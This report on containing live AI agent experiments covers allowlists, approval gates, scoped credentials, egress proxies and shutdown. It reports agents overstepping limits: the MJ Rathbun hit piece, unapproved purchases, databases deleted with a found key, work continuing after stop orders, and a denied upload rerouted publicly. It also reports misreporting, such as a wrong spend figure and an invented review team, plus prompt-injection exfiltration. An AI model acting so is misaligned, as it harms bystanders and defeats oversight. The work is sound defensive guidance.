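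A volume limit is better at containing a fault than at protecting each person the agent contacts. It can stop an agent stuck in a loop and keep the number of messages small enough for staff to read them all.

The table compares the four designs, assuming that software enforces each one and that the open account allows five new recipients a day.

| Message | Simulated mail | Listed addresses | Replies only | Open, with a cap |
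|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the FBI | Stored | Bounced | Refused | Delivered |
| Thank-you email to Pike | Stored | Bounced | Refused | Delivered |
| Mona's repeated corrections to a supplier | Stored | Delivered if the supplier is listed | One answer to each email from the supplier | Delivered |
| Comment on a stranger's GitHub project | Posted | Posted | Posted | Posted |

### Routes that an email allowlist misses

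The GitHub comment gets through every time because GitHub's servers, not the agent's email account, send any notification to the project's maintainer.

An agent can also contact people through web forms, since a website passes what the agent types to the site's owner. Mona's permit application reached the Stockholm police through an online service, and an agent with a browser could have reported its $2 fee through the FBI centre's website. Blocking all forms would hinder a working agent, because search boxes and checkouts are forms too. It is easier to allow only the few sites that the task requires.

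Nor does the allowlist apply to a new webmail account that the agent registers, the route Willison pointed out at AI Village.

The mail server checks only the address the agent used, so a permitted recipient can still forward the message to someone who isn't on the list, and a colleague's account may do this automatically. A listed address may also belong to a group, and Google warns that people who can post to its Groups might be able to bypass the delivery restriction. An experimenter should therefore list individuals and find out whether any of them forward their mail, particularly if one is another agent with an unrestricted account.

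Public posts are the hardest to cover with a list of recipients because they aren't addressed to anyone in particular. A post may harm someone the agent never messages.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a pull request to the project with a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) recorded that the agent was responding to a task labelled "good first issue". PC Gamer reported that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which attacked Shambaugh in about 1,100 words and accused him of prejudice.

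The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's account of what the agent was allowed to do. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the changes. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator told it to schedule its own checks for mentions on GitHub, respond to issues there, and set up a website where it would blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

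In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post before publication. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

An anonymous person's account of their own conduct is weak evidence, and no outsider has the agent's full logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. He found that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular GitHub activity, day and night. A human is therefore unlikely to have written it, but the operator could have sent the agent an instruction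 at any time during those hours.

The agent's permission to publish is much less doubtful. By the operator's account, the agent could post about anyone, and no person or program checked the text first. The only relevant limits were instructions in a file describing the agent's character. It was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file, which the agent could edit, also contained an instruction not to "stand down" if it was right. The operator did not know when that instruction had appeared.

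The virtual machine and separate accounts protected the operator's personal data, much as the isolated machines in *Agents of Chaos* protected the researchers' files, but they did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which made the companies less likely to notice a problem.

Some simple changes would have helped, although an email allowlist would have been useless. The operator wanted the blog so they could follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and a private page would have served that purpose just as well. The agent could also have tested its fixes on its own copies of the projects, which would have shown the operator whether the code worked. To also learn whether maintainers would accept the fixes, the operator could have restricted the agent to projects whose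 maintainers had agreed to take part.

### What a label can do

Shambaugh had identified the author as an AI agent before the post appeared, so he knew the rant didn't come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. He still spent hours that day writing a public reply to protect his reputation.

He also did not know whose agent it was and had to ask publicly for its operator to come forward. He called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to the people responsible for them, and that would require platforms to enforce this. An experimenter can do most of this voluntarily by having the email tool add a fixed signature.

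If an agent is left to identify itself, it may have a reason not to, as Mona did with the licensing officials. DB Pro, whose staff had received two emails from agents, predicted on its blog that senders would try to look more human as filters got better at spotting them. Measuring an experiment's success by the number of replies also gives the agent an incentive to look more human.

People may not want messages from an AI agent even when it discloses that it is an AI. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published messages from agents that had contacted him unprompted and said they were AI. In a comment on the post, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), one reader suggested spreading the word online, before the next models were trained, that Schneier doesn't answer such emails.

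### Opt-outs and prior consent

That suggestion amounts to a public opt-out, and it would work only if each agent learned of it and respected it. A do-not-contact list that the email tool checks before every message would be more reliable. All the agents in the experiment should share the list, or a person who complains to one may still hear from another. The list should also cover each person's GitHub and social media accounts.

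People can opt out only after receiving at least one unwanted message. If a hundred experimenters each email a developer once and stop when asked, the developer still receives a hundred emails and has to write a hundred refusals.

Some online projects already restrict contributions from AI agents. AI Weirdness, a blog about AI's odder behaviour, criticised people who let agents contribute to Wikipedia against its rules, and urged agents to accept refusals from Wikipedia and code projects. The matplotlib task was already closed to AI agents when the agent MJ Rathbun attempted it. An experimenter should read such rules before the study and block the agent's access to the sites concerned, since an agent may miss a rule or argue with it.

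*openclaw is spam like any other automated email* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for code projects. It treats automated comments, code changes and reviews as spam unless the project's owners have set them up themselves, even if the owners have said nothing against them and the agent describes itself honestly.

Disclosing that a message comes from an agent can't replace the recipient's consent, because by the time they read the disclosure, the agent has already taken some of their attention. Consent lets them decide beforehand whether to be contacted. It covers only what they agreed to, and the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* had not agreed to be named in Ash's posts.

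Asking for consent also takes up people's time, and a researcher's request is itself unsolicited. But a person can send one short request and treat silence as a no, or publish an invitation and wait for volunteers. The bigger drawback is less realism, since volunteers may be more patient with an agent than the average supplier would be.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking suppliers to accept a few AI-written enquiries among their ordinary mail over the next three months, without saying which ones. They would tell the supplier which enquiries were AI-written after it had replied. Even if a company's owner agreed to this, the employees who answer the mail would need to agree too.

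## Human sign-off before messages and purchases

An allowlist controls who can receive an agent's email but not its contents, and a card limit that allows a sensible $75 order also allows a foolish one. A person who checks each action before it takes effect can judge the email's contents and whether the order is sensible. The check works only if the agent cannot skip it. In tests, people approved many harmful actions, particularly after a long run of harmless ones.

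### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that holds an agent's action until a person decides on it. For example, when an agent tries to email a bakery, it calls its email tool with an address, a subject and a text, and the gate stores the request without sending it. A reviewer sees the full text and the address, then approves or refuses. If the reviewer approves, the gate sends the stored text and records who made the decision. For a purchase, the reviewer needs to see the goods, the seller and the total with fees.

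*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms arrived at this design independently. Their agents can pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

The approval has to apply to one exact version of the message or purchase. If the agent then raises the price or adds a recipient, the gate must cancel the approval and require a new one. Otherwise the agent could get one draft approved and send another. A program can enforce this by computing a digital fingerprint of everything the reviewer saw and comparing it with the action's fingerprint just before the action runs. The fingerprint has to cover the contents of any attachment, because an agent can replace a file without changing its name. If a reviewer corrects the draft, as Amazon's Bedrock Agents allows, the gate should send only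 the corrected version.

A reviewer may not be able to judge an action even from an exact copy of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

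### The eggs that Operator bought

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, as he described in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He logged it in to grocery delivery services, forgetting that they had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, though Operator later reported spending $19.68. Fowler had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

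OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards. The rule was at least partly an instruction to the model. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's instructions, and Willison (2025) quoted the passage telling Operator to ask for final confirmation before the last step of such tasks. When Operator failed to ask, the purchase went through on the saved card.

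Confirmation in OpenAI's products did not improve steadily after that. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*.

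In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which builds user approval into the payment itself. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then passes a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after that check. The agent never has the card number, so it could not pay this way if it failed to ask for approval.

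The wallet might not have prevented Fowler's egg purchase, because an agent logged in to a shop could still use a card the shop had on file. An experimenter who relies on a payment gate should therefore delete the saved cards from every account the agent can open. OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time periods.

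### Why the gate has to be outside the agent

An agent that runs its own approval process can skip it or make it up. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing and finance team reviewed every price change and that at least two of its members had to agree. When he asked for names, it gave four, but the team did not exist. Operators should therefore treat the approval gate's record, never the agent's report, as proof of approval.

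A product's settings can mislead an operator too. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. An unsent draft does no harm, but an experimenter who trusted the setting's name would have expected to be asked first. Before a study starts, it is worth testing the setting by having the agent email a staff member and checking that nothing arrives until someone approves it.

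When a person refuses an action, the agent must also be kept from achieving the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. Something similar happened inside Anthropic when an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A model that reviewed Claude's actions blocked the attempt, which an approval step on the email tool alone would have missed.

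### Approving every action, some actions or a plan

The best argument for requiring human approval for every action is that nobody has to predict which actions will go wrong. Few people would have predicted the vending agent's letter to MIT. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent product that asks for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Approving every action is practical for an agent that sends five emails a day.

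Requiring sign-off on every action may not be practical for an agent that sends hundreds of messages. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so beyond a certain point more requests lead to a worse outcome. This result comes from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not from a test on people, but it is the strongest case for setting a threshold so that reviewers see only the actions that matter.

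The threshold for approval should depend on more than price, because an email costs nothing to send. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a message, deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review because they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. An experimenter could require approval for the first email to anyone new, any promise and anything sent to a public authority, while letting the agent answer routine questions. A price threshold should also apply to the day's total purchases, so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting an order.

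People seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Still, a plan can reveal a problem that no single action does. A reviewer might see little wrong with one polite thank-you email, but wonder whether anyone wants them after seeing a plan to send 150.

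A plan cannot contain every sentence the agent will write, and most of AI Village's Claude agents began making up claims partway through their puzzle campaign. When a person approves a plan, software therefore needs to enforce it, for example by sending messages only to the approved recipients and blocking any change to the approved text.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the related idea of having people set rules in advance for whole categories of action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved every action. A second group decided only the actions a model passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories, such as spending money.

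The people who approved every action blocked about 60% of the extra actions, compared with 54% in the second group and 40% among those who wrote rules. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. The rules also didn't reliably save time. Approving all 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for the rule-writers, including set-up.

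Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed one extra action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. But the study is a warning to experimenters who plan to save work by setting rules in advance. Unlike a rule such as "never email a public official", "ask first" still leaves a person to decide on each request.

### What reviewers miss

Hossain and colleagues tested how the information on an approval screen affects what people approve. They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. When the screen linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, volunteers approved 24%,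 but they also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% with the short description.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the linked screen was small enough to be due to chance, although volunteers decided faster with the linked screen, taking a median of 33 seconds per decision compared with 39 for the log. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, the linked screen did no better than the log, and volunteers using either one approved 7 of 30 such requests.

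These volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. Real reviewers see far more requests, and few are harmful. Anthropic ran a test closer to those conditions. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

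Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with a model reviewer. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. A researcher using an email account in their own name would presumably take more care. But the low stakes do not explain the decline within a session as well, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

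Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), was 93%. Because most commands are safe, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it doesn't show that they trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. Many users stop reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

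*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information to judge the action, such as when it showed a short command that ran a hidden script. An email prompt would have the same problem if it read "Send message to supplier?" without showing the message.

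*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators rotate reviewers between tasks, choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, and plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them. Requiring reviewers with nothing to gain would have excluded the Wall Street Journal reporter who had to approve her own vending machine's purchases. Errors are easy to plant in an email experiment. Staff could add one faulty draft for every twenty real ones, set the gate never to send the faulty ones, and track how often the reviewer misses the mistake.

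### Models as reviewers

A model can review actions without fatigue from repeated approval prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers also reviewed, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed.

Auto mode did much worse on unclear instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted extent of the work was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 never reached the reviewing model because the agent edited files directly instead of running a command. Among the actions the model did review, it still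 missed 70% of the excessive ones and wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable ones.

Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. But those attacks were deliberately malicious, while Ji and colleagues studied agents that exceeded a vague instruction, which has caused much more trouble in live agent experiments. Nobody asked the AI Village agents to harm Rob Pike, and their thank-you email contained nothing that a model screening for dangerous actions would have flagged.

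Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* advises users to treat model review as an addition to explicit approval rules, not a replacement. An experimenter can combine model review with human approval by letting a model reject drafts but never approve them. The model would remove drafts with an obviously false claim or a missing signature, and a person would read the rest. This saves time, but a reviewer who rarely sees a bad draft may stop looking for one, which would make the planted errors more important.

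### The cost of reading 300 emails

AI Village's agents attempted to send roughly 300 emails in two weeks. At two minutes each, a reviewer would have needed ten hours to read them all, which is about 43 minutes a day, or an hour a day if staff worked only on weekdays.

Most of the emails contained errors or invented claims, so suppose that 200 were faulty. A reviewer who caught 90% would stop 180, and 20 would still go out. The table repeats this calculation with the catch rates from the two experiments on people. Those reviewers were checking other kinds of requests, so the numbers give a range, not a forecast.

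| Reviewer | Share of faulty emails caught | Faulty emails sent, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed careful reviewer | 90% | 20 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, linked screen | 76% | 48 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 45% | 110 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 173 |

Two minutes per email may also be too little. To catch the false claim that Heifer International had validated the agents' tool, a reviewer would have had to find the charity's two rejections. At five minutes per email, reviewing them all takes 25 hours.

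Approving a template would be much quicker. A person might spend 20 minutes on the template and 15 seconds on each of the 300 recipients, or about an hour and a half in total. This would also prevent the agent from inventing a testimonial halfway through the campaign, but a researcher then couldn't use the campaign to test whether agents start inventing things after ten emails.

### Whether every action that affects bystanders needs approval

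The best reason for Willison's demand for a human in the loop is that, without one, the agent's mistakes fall to people who never agreed to check its work. Ten hours of reviewing is a real burden, but the people who bear it chose to run the experiment. If they don't spend two minutes reviewing an email before it is sent, the recipient has to spend that time instead.

One objection is that approval slows the work, so the results partly measure how quickly the experiment's staff respond. The requirement is also too broad if it covers every action that affects another person. An online shop exists to take orders from strangers, and an ordinary order at the listed price creates no extra work for its staff. Approval matters more when someone has to read an unexpected message, correct the agent's mistake or make an official decision.

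The other objection is that review hides the behaviour under study, such as how the agent responds to a complaint. An agent that keeps notes may also learn from refusals and start writing to get its reviewer's approval. Experimenters can reduce both problems by letting reviewers approve or refuse drafts but not edit them, and by counting each refused draft as something the agent would have sent.

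Staff can also influence an agent without using a gate. Andon Labs' employees sometimes reminded their vending agents of the profit goal, which helped keep them on track. Such reminders in a chat may never appear in the results, whereas a gate at least records each decision.

For first contact with strangers and for applications to public offices, the case for requiring approval is stronger than either objection. Such messages are usually rare and seldom urgent, and researchers can learn most of what they want to know from the draft. Volume can be a problem, as it was at AI Village, but an experimenter can limit it to what the reviewer has time to read. Someone with half an hour a day can read 15 emails at two minutes each, so the approval gate should accept no more than 15 a day and reject the rest, because a longer queue would tempt the reviewer to skim.

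## Limiting credentials and network access

An approval gate covers only the actions an agent sends through it. If the agent finds a working credential on its computer, it can send a command directly to another company's servers without the reviewer seeing a request. Experimenters can reduce this risk by running the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable, giving its credentials very few permissions and blocking connections to unlisted sites. But a permitted site may accept posts, uploads and payments, so limiting those actions also requires restricting individual requests to the site.

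### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identified the agent as Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Notebookcheck, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given it a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The agent ran into a login problem and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file.

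Someone had created that key to manage web domains, but it could authorise any operation on the account. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway already offered keys limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious.

A key limited to staging could not have accessed the live database, but it also could not have managed the live site's domains, which PocketOS may have needed to do. A key for the live project would apparently still have allowed the deletion, because these levels limit which projects a key can access, not what it can do there. The safest key for this job would have allowed only domain changes.

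Railway recovered the data, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable too. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for programs. This delay protects the operator even when the key grants far too much access.

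The earlier case, in July 2025, involved Replit, a service for building software with AI. Its agent deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

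The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the live database. Both agents were supposed to work on a development or test copy, but both had access to the live one.

### Machines, identities and keys

A disposable machine is one that the experimenter creates for a single agent, gives only the files the task needs, and deletes afterwards. It would have kept the PocketOS key out of the agent's reach, as long as nobody copied the key onto the machine.

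The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also separates the model from the machine where its commands run. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (UK AISI, August 2025) describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it to the sandbox and reads the result. The sandbox therefore doesn't need a key to access the model or a connection to the company that hosts it.

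A sandbox can be a container, which shares the core of the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own. UK AISI provides tools for both and recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a ready-made product that gives each coding agent a small virtual machine. Models have occasionally escaped their sandboxes, so experimenters should not keep anything irreplaceable on the host.

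Deleting the machine every day would also delete the notes that a shop's agent needs the next morning. The experimenter can store the notes separately and copy them to each new machine, but should read them first, because the agent may have saved a password or a bad instruction in them.

Each agent should also have its own accounts and keys, separate from those of staff and other agents. Staff can then tell from the logs which agent did what, and can cancel one agent's access without locking out everyone else. Separate accounts do not limit what an agent does with them, however. AI Village's agents each had their own Google account and used it to join other sites.

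Short-lived keys leave fewer old keys that still work. If the PocketOS key had expired when the domain work was finished, the key the agent found would not have worked. But an agent can complete a nine-second deletion with a key that lasts an hour, so short-lived keys also need a narrow scope.

The operator can keep the real key off the agent's machine by using a proxy, a program that passes requests on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup for Claude Code when it runs in the cloud and sends changes to GitHub. The sandbox holds a substitute key that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. The proxy checks that key and confirms that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, or version, of the project. It then attaches the real key and forwards the request.

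File access needs its own limits. Anthropic argues that an agent with an open network could send out private files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that users of Cowork, its agent for office work, can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletion. The last option would suit an agent that edits documents, though the agent could still replace a good file with a bad one.

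### One request through an egress proxy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives its sandboxes no internet access unless the experimenter opts in. When a test needs particular sites, METR uses an egress proxy, which handles traffic leaving the agent's machine. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes this proxy.

Suppose an agent has to read a price list on a wholesaler's website, which requires a key. The sandbox can't connect to the website directly, so the agent's command to fetch the page sends its request to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. Programs normally encrypt web requests, but the proxy can read them because METR sets up the sandbox to trust the proxy's security certificate.

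The proxy first rewrites the web address in a standard form, so the agent cannot get around a rule by spelling the same address differently. It then checks the site, page and method against the experimenter's rules. The method is the type of request, such as GET, which normally asks for a page, or POST, which sends data such as a completed form. The proxy applies the first rule that matches and refuses the request if none does. It also refuses requests to site names that lead to private network addresses, which could belong to the experimenter's own computers.

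If the request passes, the proxy adds the wholesaler's key and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. The proxy logs the site, page, method and result, then returns the price list to the agent without giving it the key. A page that repeats requests back to the sender would reveal the key, so METR tells experimenters to name the exact pages that may receive it.

Many live agent experiments give the agent a web browser, which can't open encrypted pages through METR's proxy by default because it keeps its own list of trusted certificates. The experimenter would probably have to add the proxy's certificate to the browser and test every site the agent needs.

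A missing entry on the list can also distort the results. In METR's strict mode, the experimenter's list replaces the one that came with the task, and any site left out fails to load. A researcher who doesn't check the connection log might conclude that the agent was bad at finding suppliers.

### Permitted sites and permitted actions

The simplest proxy rule allows or blocks an entire site. If it allows GitHub so that an agent can read code, the agent could also post comments there, as AI Village's agents did on strangers' projects.

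Anthropic learned of this weakness in Cowork from an outside report. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own servers, so they were on its list of approved destinations. Hidden instructions in a file got Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now calls an entry on such a list a "capability grant", since it permits everything the site can do. It fixed the problem by having a proxy reject any request to those servers that didn't carry the session's own key.

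A preset list of allowed sites can grant broad access. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has no internet access by default when it works in the cloud. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list that users can choose, made up of sites programmers often need, including github.com and google.com. Before using this list in a live agent experiment, a researcher should check whether the google.com entry also allows access to Gmail.

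OpenAI and METR can both limit requests to permitted sites to HTTP methods that normally only read data, such as GET. METR's proxy does this by default for named sites, with an exception that lets an agent copy a project from GitHub but not upload changes. This restriction would have stopped AI Village's GitHub comments. However, an agent can still put private data in the web address it requests, and some sites act on a GET request, for example by confirming a booking when someone opens a link.

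More detailed rules specify the methods and pages the agent may use. The table shows how each approach handles requests to a site already on the list.

| Request to a permitted site | Any request allowed | Reading methods only | Listed methods and pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a product page | Passes | Passes | Passes if listed |
| Add goods to a basket | Passes | Usually blocked | Passes if listed |
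| Upload a file | Passes | Usually blocked | Blocked unless listed |
| Place an order | Passes | Usually blocked | Blocked unless listed |
| Put private data in a web address | Passes | Passes | Passes if the page is listed |

Even the restrictions in the last column cannot block a foolish order without also blocking a sensible one, because both go to the same checkout page. METR's *Isolation Levels* recommends adding human approval for high-risk tests.

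These rules don't cover web searches that run on the model company's servers, because that traffic never passes through the sandbox. METR treats switching on such a tool as granting network access. An experimenter who has allowed only certain sites should therefore switch the tool off or accept that the agent can read many others.

### Measured effects and costs

Anthropic reported that permission prompts fell by 84% after it added a sandbox to its own product, Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, the agent could change files in its working folder without asking, but it had no network access by default. The figure doesn't measure accidents, but reviewers with fewer prompts to read should be less tired and more attentive.

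An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 provides a better reason for the sandbox. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions, one of which was to send the colleague's cloud keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a model screening for attacks would have had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would work in such a case. All 25 attempts used the same instructions, so the result shows only how reliably that one trick worked.

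Stricter isolation can slow the agent down. One of METR's virtual machine settings records every program before it starts. In a test on half a processor, the machine started about 35 programs a second with recording and about 410 without it. The slowdown would hardly affect an agent writing emails, but it could make a programming agent run out of time. Some of METR's sandboxes also prevent browsers from using their own built-in protection.

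Isolation can also hide the agent's actions from the people monitoring it. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but this does not help them stop an action in progress.

Anthropic also found that established isolation software held up well, while the flaws appeared in Anthropic's own additions, including the proxy that allowed the upload. A small research team would do better to configure existing tools than to write its own proxy.

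### Blocking the final submission

Researchers can watch an agent use real websites without real consequences by blocking only the last request. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on 144 live sites. A person first completed each task and identified the request that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent later sent a matching request, software connected to its browser recorded the contents and blocked the request.

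The agents therefore have to deal with real logins, changing pages, forms with strict input rules and defences against bots. A blanket ban on sending data would have made that impossible. Besides the final requests, the agents sent 177,687 requests that carried data, about 145 per run, almost all for advertising, tracking and normal page functions.

The recorded submission also shows exactly what the agent would have sent. In one run, the agent made up a phone number for a form on the website of Make-A-Wish, a charity.

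When a submission is blocked, nobody sees how the recipient responds, and the same would have been true if Mona's permit sketch had been held back. ClawBench ends a run once it blocks the final request, so it can't measure whether an agent pesters a supplier with corrections or honours a deal. Running a shop for a month also involves tasks with several irreversible steps and real payments that can't be safely intercepted, both of which Zhang and colleagues left out.

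The blocker worked in all 153 human runs and never stopped ordinary browsing. This was a fairly easy test, because the people followed the route the blocker was built for. Agents triggered it in only 111 of 1,224 runs. Zhang and colleagues also checked 464 other requests containing words such as "submit" or "checkout" and found that none completed an irreversible action.

Agents sometimes left the assigned site. One assigned to apply for a flat on Zillow switched to a contact message on another rental site. A blocker that recognises only Zillow's application form would not block that message. Adding a list of permitted sites would help, but the list would have to include the outside services each site needs, such as its payment company.

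Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks, but newer models have since overtaken all eight. An agent could pass without reaching a blocked request if it did everything correctly up to an obstacle it was not expected to overcome, such as a phone check. The eight models' scores add up to about 215 successful runs, nearly twice the number of runs that reached a blocked request, so at least 104 of the successes give no direct evidence that the agent would have sent the right final request.

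Blocking the last step still leaves some effects on the sites. Agents loaded pages and created accounts with disposable email addresses, and some tried to get past checks meant to keep out automated visitors. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to respect sites' policies and avoid heavy traffic.

An experimenter who needs some submissions to go through could hold the final request for a reviewer to approve instead of discarding it. The reviewer would have to decide quickly, because many sites empty the basket or log the user out after a few minutes.

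## Stopping an agent and cleaning up afterwards

Narrow credentials and network rules limit the damage an agent can do, but an experimenter also needs a way to stop it in the middle of a mistake. A full shutdown usually requires asking the agent to stop, ending the program that runs it, cancelling its credentials, and undoing and settling what it has already done. In February 2026, a researcher at Meta told her agent three times to stop deleting her email, but it kept going until she ended the program.

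### What each kind of stopping leaves behind

A request to stop reaches the model as text, and the model may not follow it. Even a formal cancel command may depend on the agent's cooperation. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* (2026), the manual page for one such command, calls cancellation "cooperative" and notes that the agent may already have finished.

Ending the running program that calls the model stops that program regardless of what the model would have written next. But other programs the agent started may still be running, and a scheduled job can start a new process hours later.

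Reopening the program can also restart the work. Willison noted that in Anthropic's Cowork, a scheduled task that was due while the app was closed runs automatically when the app reopens. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) announced in September that some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but an operator who reopens the program to find out what went wrong may restart the agent.

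Revoking (cancelling) an agent's passwords, keys, tokens or cards helps even if nobody can find the machine it is running on. But the agent keeps running and may look for another way in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, had searched for a key after a login problem.

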